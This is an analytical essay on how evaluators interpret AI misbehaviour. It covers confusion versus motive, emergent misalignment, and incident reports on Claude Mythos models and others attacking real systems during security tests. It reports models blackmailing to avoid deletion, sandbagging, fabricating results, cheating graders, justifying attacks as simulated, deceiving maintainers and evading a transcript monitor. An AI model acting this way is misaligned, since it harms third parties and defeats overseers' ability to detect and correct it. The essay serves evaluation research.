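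In another, models blackmailed people who were about to delete them. Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction from the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The odds ratio is about 28, far larger than the typical effects in the institute's study.

This shows that the prompt caused most of the blackmail, but 18% is still a very high rate for blackmail. Whether the instruction counts as innocent is also debatable. It doesn't mention blackmail or tell the model to protect itself, but it does direct the model's attention to threats against its goals. Järviniemi and colleagues used nearly the same sentence in their experiment, where they counted it as non-strategic. (The 86% describes an older model. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail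 tests.)

Other cases on the list had explanations that an evaluator would be unlikely to guess from the act. Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic among the real ones. The model had apparently taken the material for an attempt to hijack it, which its training had taught it to ignore, though an evaluator might think it was protecting the company. Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool and broke that rule after the tool stopped working properly. It followed the rule once the instructions covered what to do if the tool malfunctioned.

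The researchers say they compiled the ten cases to persuade readers that innocent explanations for worrying behaviour are common. Because they chose the cases to make that point, an evaluator can't use them to estimate how often such behaviour turns out to be innocent, just as nobody could estimate how often cardiologists commit crimes from a list of crimes by cardiologists.

### What an edited prompt removes

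A clearer instruction may stop a bad act by removing or overruling a motive as well as by clearing up confusion, so its success doesn't show that the model was only confused. A model with a weak tendency to avoid being shut down might obey a clear order to allow shutdown, just as an employee who dislikes a rule may obey it once his manager repeats it.

Suppose that after the clarification, a confused model would stop resisting shutdown 95% of the time, a model with a weak motive to survive 60% of the time, and one with a strong motive 5% of the time. These numbers are invented. If the resistance stops, the odds of confusion relative to a strong motive rise by a factor of 19, but the odds of confusion relative to a weak motive rise by a factor of only about 1.6. The result is good evidence against a strong motive, but it barely distinguishes confusion from a weak one, which could matter when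 nobody has given a clear order.

Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. It often cheated by copying answers from the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the harness made it note after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The researchers attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement. But a model can also infer from having to write the note that somebody cares about this kind of cheating and may be checking, so a model that had known all along that it was cheating might stop too. Testers could compare how often the model cheats when it believes someone will read its notes and when it believes nobody will.

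*Why Did My Model Do That?*, an earlier post by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues from the same project, says that the main difficulty with such experiments is knowing what an edit changes. The researchers asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs.

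Replacing the review with a dull one reduced the rate to zero, so something in the review was responsible. Removing only the ethical content reduced it to 35%, the largest effect of any single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers combined several edits that removed different possible reasons, such as legal duties and harm to investors.

Some reasons became visible only after the researchers removed others. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it clearly reduced the warnings once several other motives were gone. An investigator who changed only the country would have wrongly concluded that it didn't matter. Any test that changes one thing at a time has this problem. The formula in the institute's study has it too, because it gives each factor the same effect on the odds regardless of the others.

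How often the model gave a warning also depended on who the email was going to. It gave one in 88% of runs when the recipient was the company's board, but in only 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator, although either could have done something about the abuses. The rate for landlords was 11%. The ethical content was the strongest single cause of the warnings, but a model moved by ethics alone would have warned these recipients at more similar rates.

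Researchers have disagreed over how far confusion can explain *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one test for sandbagging, a model reads documents saying that its developers won't release it if it answers too many mathematics questions correctly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that in a close variant of this test, the model DeepSeek R1 often took the documents as an instruction to do badly.

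In the comments on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a researcher who had tested OpenAI's o3 defended a different conclusion, that following instructions and trying to please an imagined grader did not fully explain why o3 underperformed. To the researcher, o3 seemed to be acting at least partly to avoid the consequences described in the scenario, such as losing abilities or not being released. The researcher did not claim that this amounted to self-preservation.

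The researcher also complains that people respond to almost any evidence of misalignment by saying "the model is confused". In one test, o3 graded its own transcripts and concluded that obviously nobody would believe it had merely been confused, but the researcher points out that people do believe this.

Both accounts could be right, because they concern different models. But the complaint identifies a weakness in how people use the word "confused". An evaluator who blames confusion should say what the model misunderstood and which clarification would stop the behaviour. If the model carries on after several such clarifications, confusion becomes much less likely. Without such a prediction, an evaluator could excuse any bad act as confusion. A capable model that meant to do harm would then have good reason to choose acts that look like mistakes.

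### Whether one kind of bad act predicts others

Once an evaluator knows that a model did something deliberately, she will want to know what else it might do. Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that this may be hard to guess, since two of their scenarios give almost opposite rankings of the same two models.

| Unsanctioned act | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Not sending an email the user had asked for | 59% | 22% |
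| Leaking information about an espionage operation after a faked official request | Less than 0.1% | 77% |

GPT-5 did nothing unsanctioned in about 5,300 runs across ten of the eleven scenarios. In the other, 30% of runs counted as unsanctioned because GPT-5 wrote a review without pointing out an automated system's wrong decision. The researchers say confusion can explain some of these cases. An evaluator who saw only this one scenario would have badly misjudged the model.

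The best evidence that bad behaviour can spread comes from training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with hidden security flaws, could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later example. Training Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions from 0% to about 41%.

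A single misaligned answer would be very strong evidence of which of those two versions of the model the evaluator had. But she rarely has only those two possibilities to choose between. When an ordinary coding assistant writes insecure code, she doesn't know whether its training has also made it worse in other ways.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models usually learn the narrow task first and become broadly misaligned only with further training. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the broad misbehaviour and kept more than 90% of the performance on the narrow task. At that stage, a model trained to write insecure code would write it well and still behave acceptably elsewhere, so the insecure code alone doesn't show whether the model is broadly misaligned.

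Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models, and mainly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, and the Llama model with the 41% rate has only 70 billion parameters. Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the usual score changes substantially when a different model judges the same answers, and that it doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, which may also make answers worse.

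Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that an affected model's misbehaviour varied from question to question. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted whether it would misbehave on that question afterwards. This suggests that the training acts on tendencies the model already has, rather than simply making it worse at everything.

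Nobody has established why a model trained on insecure code behaves badly in unrelated conversations. One possibility is that it learns to play a bad character, which then appears in those conversations. The 2025 post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that the training weakens the habits of a polite assistant, so the model's answers become more like the human writing it first learned from. In the post's experiment, a judging model rated the retrained model's answers as far more likely to have come from a human than the original model's. An evaluator should expect further malice if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, she should expect the sorts of things people say, some of them unpleasant.

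Retrained models can also describe how they have changed. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that their self-descriptions match their behaviour, even when they are shown no examples of it. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained them back towards good behaviour. The harmfulness of the models' answers, their stated intentions and their ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90.

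Asking a model about itself could therefore be an easy first check. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were observing themselves or repeating a description of the character they had learned to play. The results also don't show that a model would answer honestly if it had reason to hide something.

A model that seems cured may still have the problem in some conditions. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, reports that three remedies suppressed emergent misalignment on the standard test, but it returned when prompts resembled the original bad training data. The remedies mask the disposition in ordinary conditions, as packing masks the fragility of a glass. To find out whether insecure code is a sign of something wider, testers should therefore test other kinds of bad behaviour directly and include some prompts that look like coding tasks.

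Some bad dispositions appear only in limited circumstances, which should reassure evaluators. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously at puzzles and that changing its instructions hardly reduced the cheating. Most of the cheating stopped when it played against a human. The researchers would have been more worried if it had cheated the human as readily.

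### Where these tests can mislead

The forensic method begins with the chain of thought, but a model's reasoning text can leave out what influenced it. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers added hints about the right answer to test questions. Models often changed their answer to match the hint, but their reasoning disclosed using it in only 20% to 30% of cases. Reasoning can also include too many motives, as when Kimi K2.5 gave many at once for its warnings to investors. The ethical content that had the greatest effect was not the reason it gave most often.

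Misleading reasoning does less damage if investigators use it only to form hypotheses for later tests, since those tests will usually rule out a false lead. A motive that never appears in the text is a bigger problem because nobody may think to test for it. The method's developers therefore worry about future models whose reasoning people can't read. Even with a perfectly reliable way to answer yes-or-no questions about a model, investigators would still need to know which questions to ask.

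Test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises the test. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, the Claude 4.5 models wrote most often that they might be in a test. The experimental factors also changed how often they did so. A scenario with conflicting goals might therefore affect a model's behaviour partly by seeming less real.

Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes work by Lindner and colleagues in which Gemini models realised that a scenario was testing for a particular bad act and then did it on purpose. Other Gemini runs treated the scenario as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences. In these cases, a test would overstate how badly the model behaves in real use.

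Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that notices its situation seems artificial from one that works out what the test measures and acts accordingly. In the investor experiment, Kimi K2.5 said it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. That is reassuring, though the comparison can't identify runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

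The most basic doubt is whether a model has a motive to find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits Jack Lindsey with much of its discussion of this problem. One part of a model might produce a bad act while another represents the act as wrong, and the model might hold a belief at one point in a text and not at the next. The underlying language model may also influence what the assistant does in ways the assistant couldn't report. In one of Singh and colleagues' investigations, DeepSeek R1 deceived for a reason few people would have guessed from human experience. It did so to stay consistent with earlier actions that appeared to be its own but that the researchers had written.

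The researchers use "motivation" in a weak sense, to mean any simple, easily described factor that helps explain what a model does in many different situations. By that standard, Kimi K2 Thinking is lazy if "it avoids long work" correctly predicts when it will take shortcuts in new tasks, whatever is happening inside it. An evaluator could likewise call the coding assistant careless when it runs out of disk space, and could test this by filling the disk in a project the assistant has never seen.

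## How published incident reports reached their verdicts

Outside evaluators can rarely run such tests themselves, so they often depend on what developers publish about their own models' failures. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic described one model as both its best-aligned and its riskiest. In September it withdrew the explanation it had given in July for its models' attacks on real organisations.

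### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers. In the system card (a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and observed failures), Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far, meaning it came closest to behaving as the company intended. But Anthropic also thought the model probably posed a greater risk from misalignment than any it had released before. Anthropic's separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeats both judgements and puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

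Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may put her clients in more danger, because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places.

How well a model is aligned mostly concerns how often it misbehaves in a given situation. The risk also depends on how much work people give it, how closely they watch it and how much damage a failure does:

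expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × chance that nobody stops the failure × average harm per unstopped failure

Suppose an older model does 1,000 tasks a day and misbehaves seriously in one task in 10,000. People stop half the failures, and each of the others costs $1,000. The expected loss is $50 a day. Its successor misbehaves seriously in only one task in 50,000. Because the successor is more capable and reliable, its developer gives it 10,000 tasks a day, stops only one failure in five, and lets it work on systems where a failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is now $1,600 a day, 32 times as much, although the failure rate has fallen by four-fifths. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic reported something about each part of the calculation.

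| Part of the risk | What Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | It was dishonest about getting around an obstacle, or tried to hide it, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single outputs of the model) |
| Severity | It occasionally took reckless measures to finish a hard task, and an extreme case might leave a permanent security hole |
| Capability | It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days |
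| Autonomy | Staff used it widely, often with more access and less human checking than earlier models had |

A model's capability also affects the chance of stopping a failure. In one test, a model has to carry out a secret second task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, while earlier models almost never did.

A rate below 0.0002% means less than one completion in 500,000, but an evaluator can't work out from the rate alone how many cover-ups there were. A million completions would contain at most two, and a billion could contain up to 2,000. A long job also involves many completions, so the rate per job would be higher. The figure comes from an automatic search of Anthropic's records, and such a search would be most likely to miss the cover-ups that worked best. It also excludes the more common cases in which the model openly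 ignored an instruction so that it could get past an obstacle.

### Failures by earlier versions

All the severe incidents of this kind that Anthropic saw involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. After employees saw such behaviour in early use, the company added training exercises that penalised the model for giving itself extra access or for destroying things to get past an obstacle. The incidents are therefore fairly weak evidence of how often the released version misbehaves.

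These incidents are much better evidence about Anthropic's testing. The most worrying behaviour in the early period came up in employees' real work, not in the company's tests. Anthropic admits it didn't know how much risk the model posed when it first let employees use it, and it had also shared these earlier versions with some outside users. There is no reason to discount the incidents when judging whether Anthropic will find the next model's faults before people start relying on it.

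Two outside partners also tested early versions. Andon Labs ran a business simulation with instructions to maximise profit and found an early version substantially more aggressive than two earlier Claude models. Another partner gave an early version AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and that version was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage.

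The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepts that the model can be both the best-aligned and the most dangerous when it fails. He expects people to give it more important work and supervise it less. But he also warns that a model may look highly aligned when it isn't.

Because the model might recognise when it was being tested, Anthropic relied heavily on records of real work. It also repeated several tests while suppressing the model's internal signals that it was in a test. With those signals suppressed, the model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but its tendency to deceive people or seek power changed little. Both checks have limits, because ordinary work contains few extreme situations and the suppression might not work on every model.

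Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April states that the company has an achievable path to keeping risks low. The 10 April revision limits this claim to failures like those already found in Mythos Preview. The change matters because evidence about known failures can't show that a developer will be able to control different ones.

### The July reading of the security tests

In the hacking exercises described earlier, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and in the most serious case Claude Mythos 5 also published harmful software. Anthropic disclosed three of the four incidents on 30 July and stated that no model had deliberately tried to escape its test environment. It called the incidents closer to operational failures, meaning faults in how people had set up and run the tests. In their reasoning, the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic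 concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

This had some support, since people had set up the tests wrongly. The models also ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its public products, although they had been through its normal safety training.

But a model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it believes so. A sincerely mistaken model would make that statement, but so might one looking for an excuse to continue. By August, the press was stating as fact that the model had been mistaken, and The Record reported that the agent in the most serious incident "mistakenly believed it was operating within its guardrails".

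In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation. It wrote that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

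### What changed the verdict on Mythos 5

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could tell from its evidence that it was dealing with real systems. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled its evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

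Part of this gap arises because the researchers directly asked the separate instances whether each result looked real. Nobody asked the model in the incident, and in 27% of its actions it didn't address whether the results were real. But in 72% it described them as simulated, so these omissions don't explain most of the gap.

Mythos 5 also had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, because its instructions said there was no internet access. Suppose it began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result was twice as likely to come from a real system. Seven independent results would then make a real connection more likely than a simulation, and the model took nearly 1,900 actions. But the results weren't really independent, because a model that believes it is in a perfect copy of the internet will expect everything in it to look real. Such a model would need some other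 way to check, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

The next experiments used resampling, which means re-running a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it sees. If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, stronger signs that they were real should have made it attack less often. Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to its harmful plan. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, a similar share to before.

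In re-runs where Anthropic inserted a line saying that the system was on the public internet and was not a copy, Mythos 5 never continued with its original action. In 22% of these re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A sincerely mistaken model might produce some of these results, since it could say that a target might be real while thinking it very unlikely. At one point in the transcript, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered its answer to 2% or less. Even if the first answer was sincere, a 5% chance of attacking a real organisation was a good reason to stop and check, so judging the model reckless doesn't require settling what it believed.

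Other findings suggest that the model's stated beliefs depended on more than the evidence. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model chose its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of answers. That figure later fell almost to zero and stayed there while the model carried out the plan. In a separate comparison, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

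The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came right before the model's next turn, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. A single warning at the start of a long session would probably work badly as a safeguard on such a model.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with tools meant to translate it into words. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and a signal described as "building a justification" may mean only that the model was writing one. Anthropic treats the results as weak support. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

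### A similar attack by Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but it didn't claim that the company was simulated. It had found a business with almost the same name as the fictional target and assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. When researchers questioned it at different points in the transcript, it said the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had permission to use the company's system in 75%.

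The two models responded to different changes:

| Change to the transcript | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 45% acted outside the exercise | 69% continued to use the real company's system |
| More signs that the system was real | No significant change | 67% continued |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | No matching test | 23% continued, nearly all only reading |
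| A direct statement | Told that the system was real, 0% took the original action | Told that access was prohibited, 0% continued |

Opus 4.7's main problem seems to have been carelessly assuming it had permission. It questioned who owned the system, or whether it was allowed in, in only 1.5% of re-runs. But when researchers asked who exactly had given it permission, it always answered that nobody had. A company using Opus 4.7 could expect a clear notice on forbidden systems to prevent most of the damage. Relying on Mythos 5 to recognize that a system was real would be less wise.

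The contrast between the two models is less clear because Anthropic didn't make the same changes for both. Both carried on despite extra signs that the situation was real, but largely stopped after a direct statement. A notice about permission might have worked on Mythos 5 too.

Testing other models in the same situation helps show whether a failure comes from the model or the situation. Anthropic had several Claude models choose the next step at the decisive point in each transcript. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time, most of the others did so half the time or less, and Claude Opus 5 never did. In the Opus 4.7 transcript, Opus 4.7 went ahead about 83% of the time, and most of the others did so 59% to 80% of the time. By Kelley's test, Mythos 5's attack is more informative about that particular model, while Opus 4.7's mistake is one that many models would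 make in that situation. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar misconfigured test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website that shared the fictional company's name.

(These replays are only a rough guide. Each model was continuing a transcript that another model had begun, and it chose only one step.)

### When stopping was partly luck

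The third incident involved an unreleased research model that spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete copy of the internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company off limits and stopped. A reader of that transcript would naturally credit the model with having a limit it would not cross.

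A single act, good or bad, can mislead an evaluator. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if most runs had settled into a pattern of continuing, they might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

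In another experiment, Anthropic told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then behaved very differently, and always gave up within four turns of its original target ceasing to work. This suggests that it had partly been reacting to having no acceptable way to fail.

The fourth incident suggests the same. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it. A fault in the testing software prevented this, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the session. It also attacked a third party without asking whether it had permission. Anthropic worries less about this incident than about the other three, though it has studied this one in less depth.

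### Whether it was a new kind of misalignment

Anthropic concluded that the incidents were more severe than anything it had previously reported but were not a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond each model's assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. It had also seen milder forms of the same faults before. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical.

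The evidence supports this verdict fairly well if a "kind" of misalignment means a kind of motive. A model that secretly wanted to do damage would have had little reason to stop when it learned that the damage was real, but Mythos 5 stopped its original action. The research model and the early Opus 4.6 gave up, or tried to, when their tasks became impossible.

Anthropic's findings about training also point to a familiar cause. During training, Mythos 5 had sometimes excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the websites it was using were fake, which was true at the time. Anthropic had made two versions of the model, one of which was trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. The company released the other because employees found it easier to work with, and it now calls removing those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained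 a copy of a half-finished Mythos 5 on more exercises of this type. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

The verdict is less convincing about oversight. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts after the event, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 may not have been trying to fool anyone, but its excuses would still have hidden the attack. It was also more candid in notes that it thought its operators would not read, which is at least a mild form of concealment.

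The verdict also left out an important incident. From 25 to 28 July, models in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reports that it reviewed 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 19 such cases in ten of them. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainers of a real software project into accepting harmful code, and one maintainer rejected the code.

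iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model denied wrongdoing when another user raised the alarm, then submitted a new harmful version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accident. Anthropic said its September post did not cover this incident. Its statement that Claude never tried to conceal its actions applies only to the four incidents it assessed, so it does not describe Mythos 5 in general.

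The institute also used stronger language about how new the behaviour was. The Record quotes it as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors". In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute said it had never before seen a model deceive a real person so seriously without being prompted. The two verdicts don't flatly contradict each other, because Anthropic was asking whether the underlying fault was familiar, while the institute was describing conduct it hadn't seen before. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had hidden some of their actions from users, so Anthropic had seen some concealment in pursuit of a task before.

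It was also unclear at first whether Mythos 5 had understood what it was doing. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The model concluded in its reasoning that the website was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently still treated the people on it as part of the test.

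Newer evidence makes Mythos 5 look worse. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes analyses that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. The institute found that the model kept going even after repeatedly receiving information that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, and often after acknowledging that this could cause harm. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

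These results seem to conflict with the September experiment, in which one plain statement always stopped the original action. The two tests used different transcripts and wording, and the model may not have believed what it was told about the person, which might explain the difference. Even so, the September result no longer supports a general claim that Mythos 5 stops once it learns that a target is real. That weakens one of the better reasons for thinking the model had only read the evidence carelessly.

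### What motivated OpenAI's agents

In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. They found that the reason the agents most often gave for the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Like Anthropic's July reading, this account of motive depends heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

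But an admission of cheating is better evidence than an excuse. A model might write "This is only a simulation" whether or not it was true, because it excuses the act. It is harder to see why an agent would write "I want to trick the scorer" if its real aim was innocent, though the admission could still hide or omit a worse motive. Many agents made this admission, and although they influenced one another, they were independent enough that a chance remark is an unlikely explanation.

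Anthropic's simulation of the attack gives some indirect support to the explanation that the agents attacked to beat the scorer. If they did, training a model to exploit flaws in its scoring should make it more likely to attack. None of the ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit such flaws did so in 38% of runs. The simulation used a different company's model in a much simpler situation, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

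METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. The first stage lasts eight weeks and had not produced findings when Anthropic published its September assessment. Until METR reports, the fullest explanation of the attacks by Anthropic's models is Anthropic's own.

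### Who wrote the reports, and from how many cases

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people interpret these incidents. An "operational failure" by a testing partner damages the company less than misalignment in a model it sells, and a familiar fault sounds easier to repair than a new one. Its September assessment is still evidence of some candour. The company gave up the more favourable explanation, admitted a mistake in training and published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation, which a developer would be less likely to do if it cared only about its reputation. But Anthropic also chose which experiments to run and report.

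The institute wasn't neutral about its case either, because it had run the tests in which the models reached real people and had to explain its own conduct.

The small number of incidents is harder to overcome. The four incidents involved seven runs by four models, and the detailed findings about Mythos 5 come from one run. Re-running a transcript a thousand times gives a precise estimate of what the model does from that point, but it is little evidence of what the model does elsewhere. The re-runs also start after the model's earlier actions, which made it more likely to continue. This may be why the September and October results differ so much.

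The investigators also knew that the internet was real, and in hindsight every genuine web address in the transcript looks like a clue that the model should have noticed. Showing the evidence to separate instances of the model without telling them the outcome was a good precaution. Anthropic used the same method to find that the research model was biased. Separate instances judged 66% of its evidence to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% to be. But people who knew the outcome still chose which moments in the transcripts to test.

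Many of the percentages come from other AI models that Anthropic used to classify thousands of answers. Its researchers read the answers these graders flagged, but they couldn't check everything. They trust comparisons between conditions more than single rates. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of answers, those errors could account for half of a reported 4% rate but would hardly affect a rise from 11% to 88%.

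The monitor that missed Mythos 5's attack was itself a Claude model, and the attacker's reasoning misled it. A grader that reads the same reasoning might be misled too. This would be a more serious grading error, and it would occur in every condition. Anthropic could test for it by having people grade a random sample of the answers, including ones the graders had not flagged, without knowing which condition each came from.
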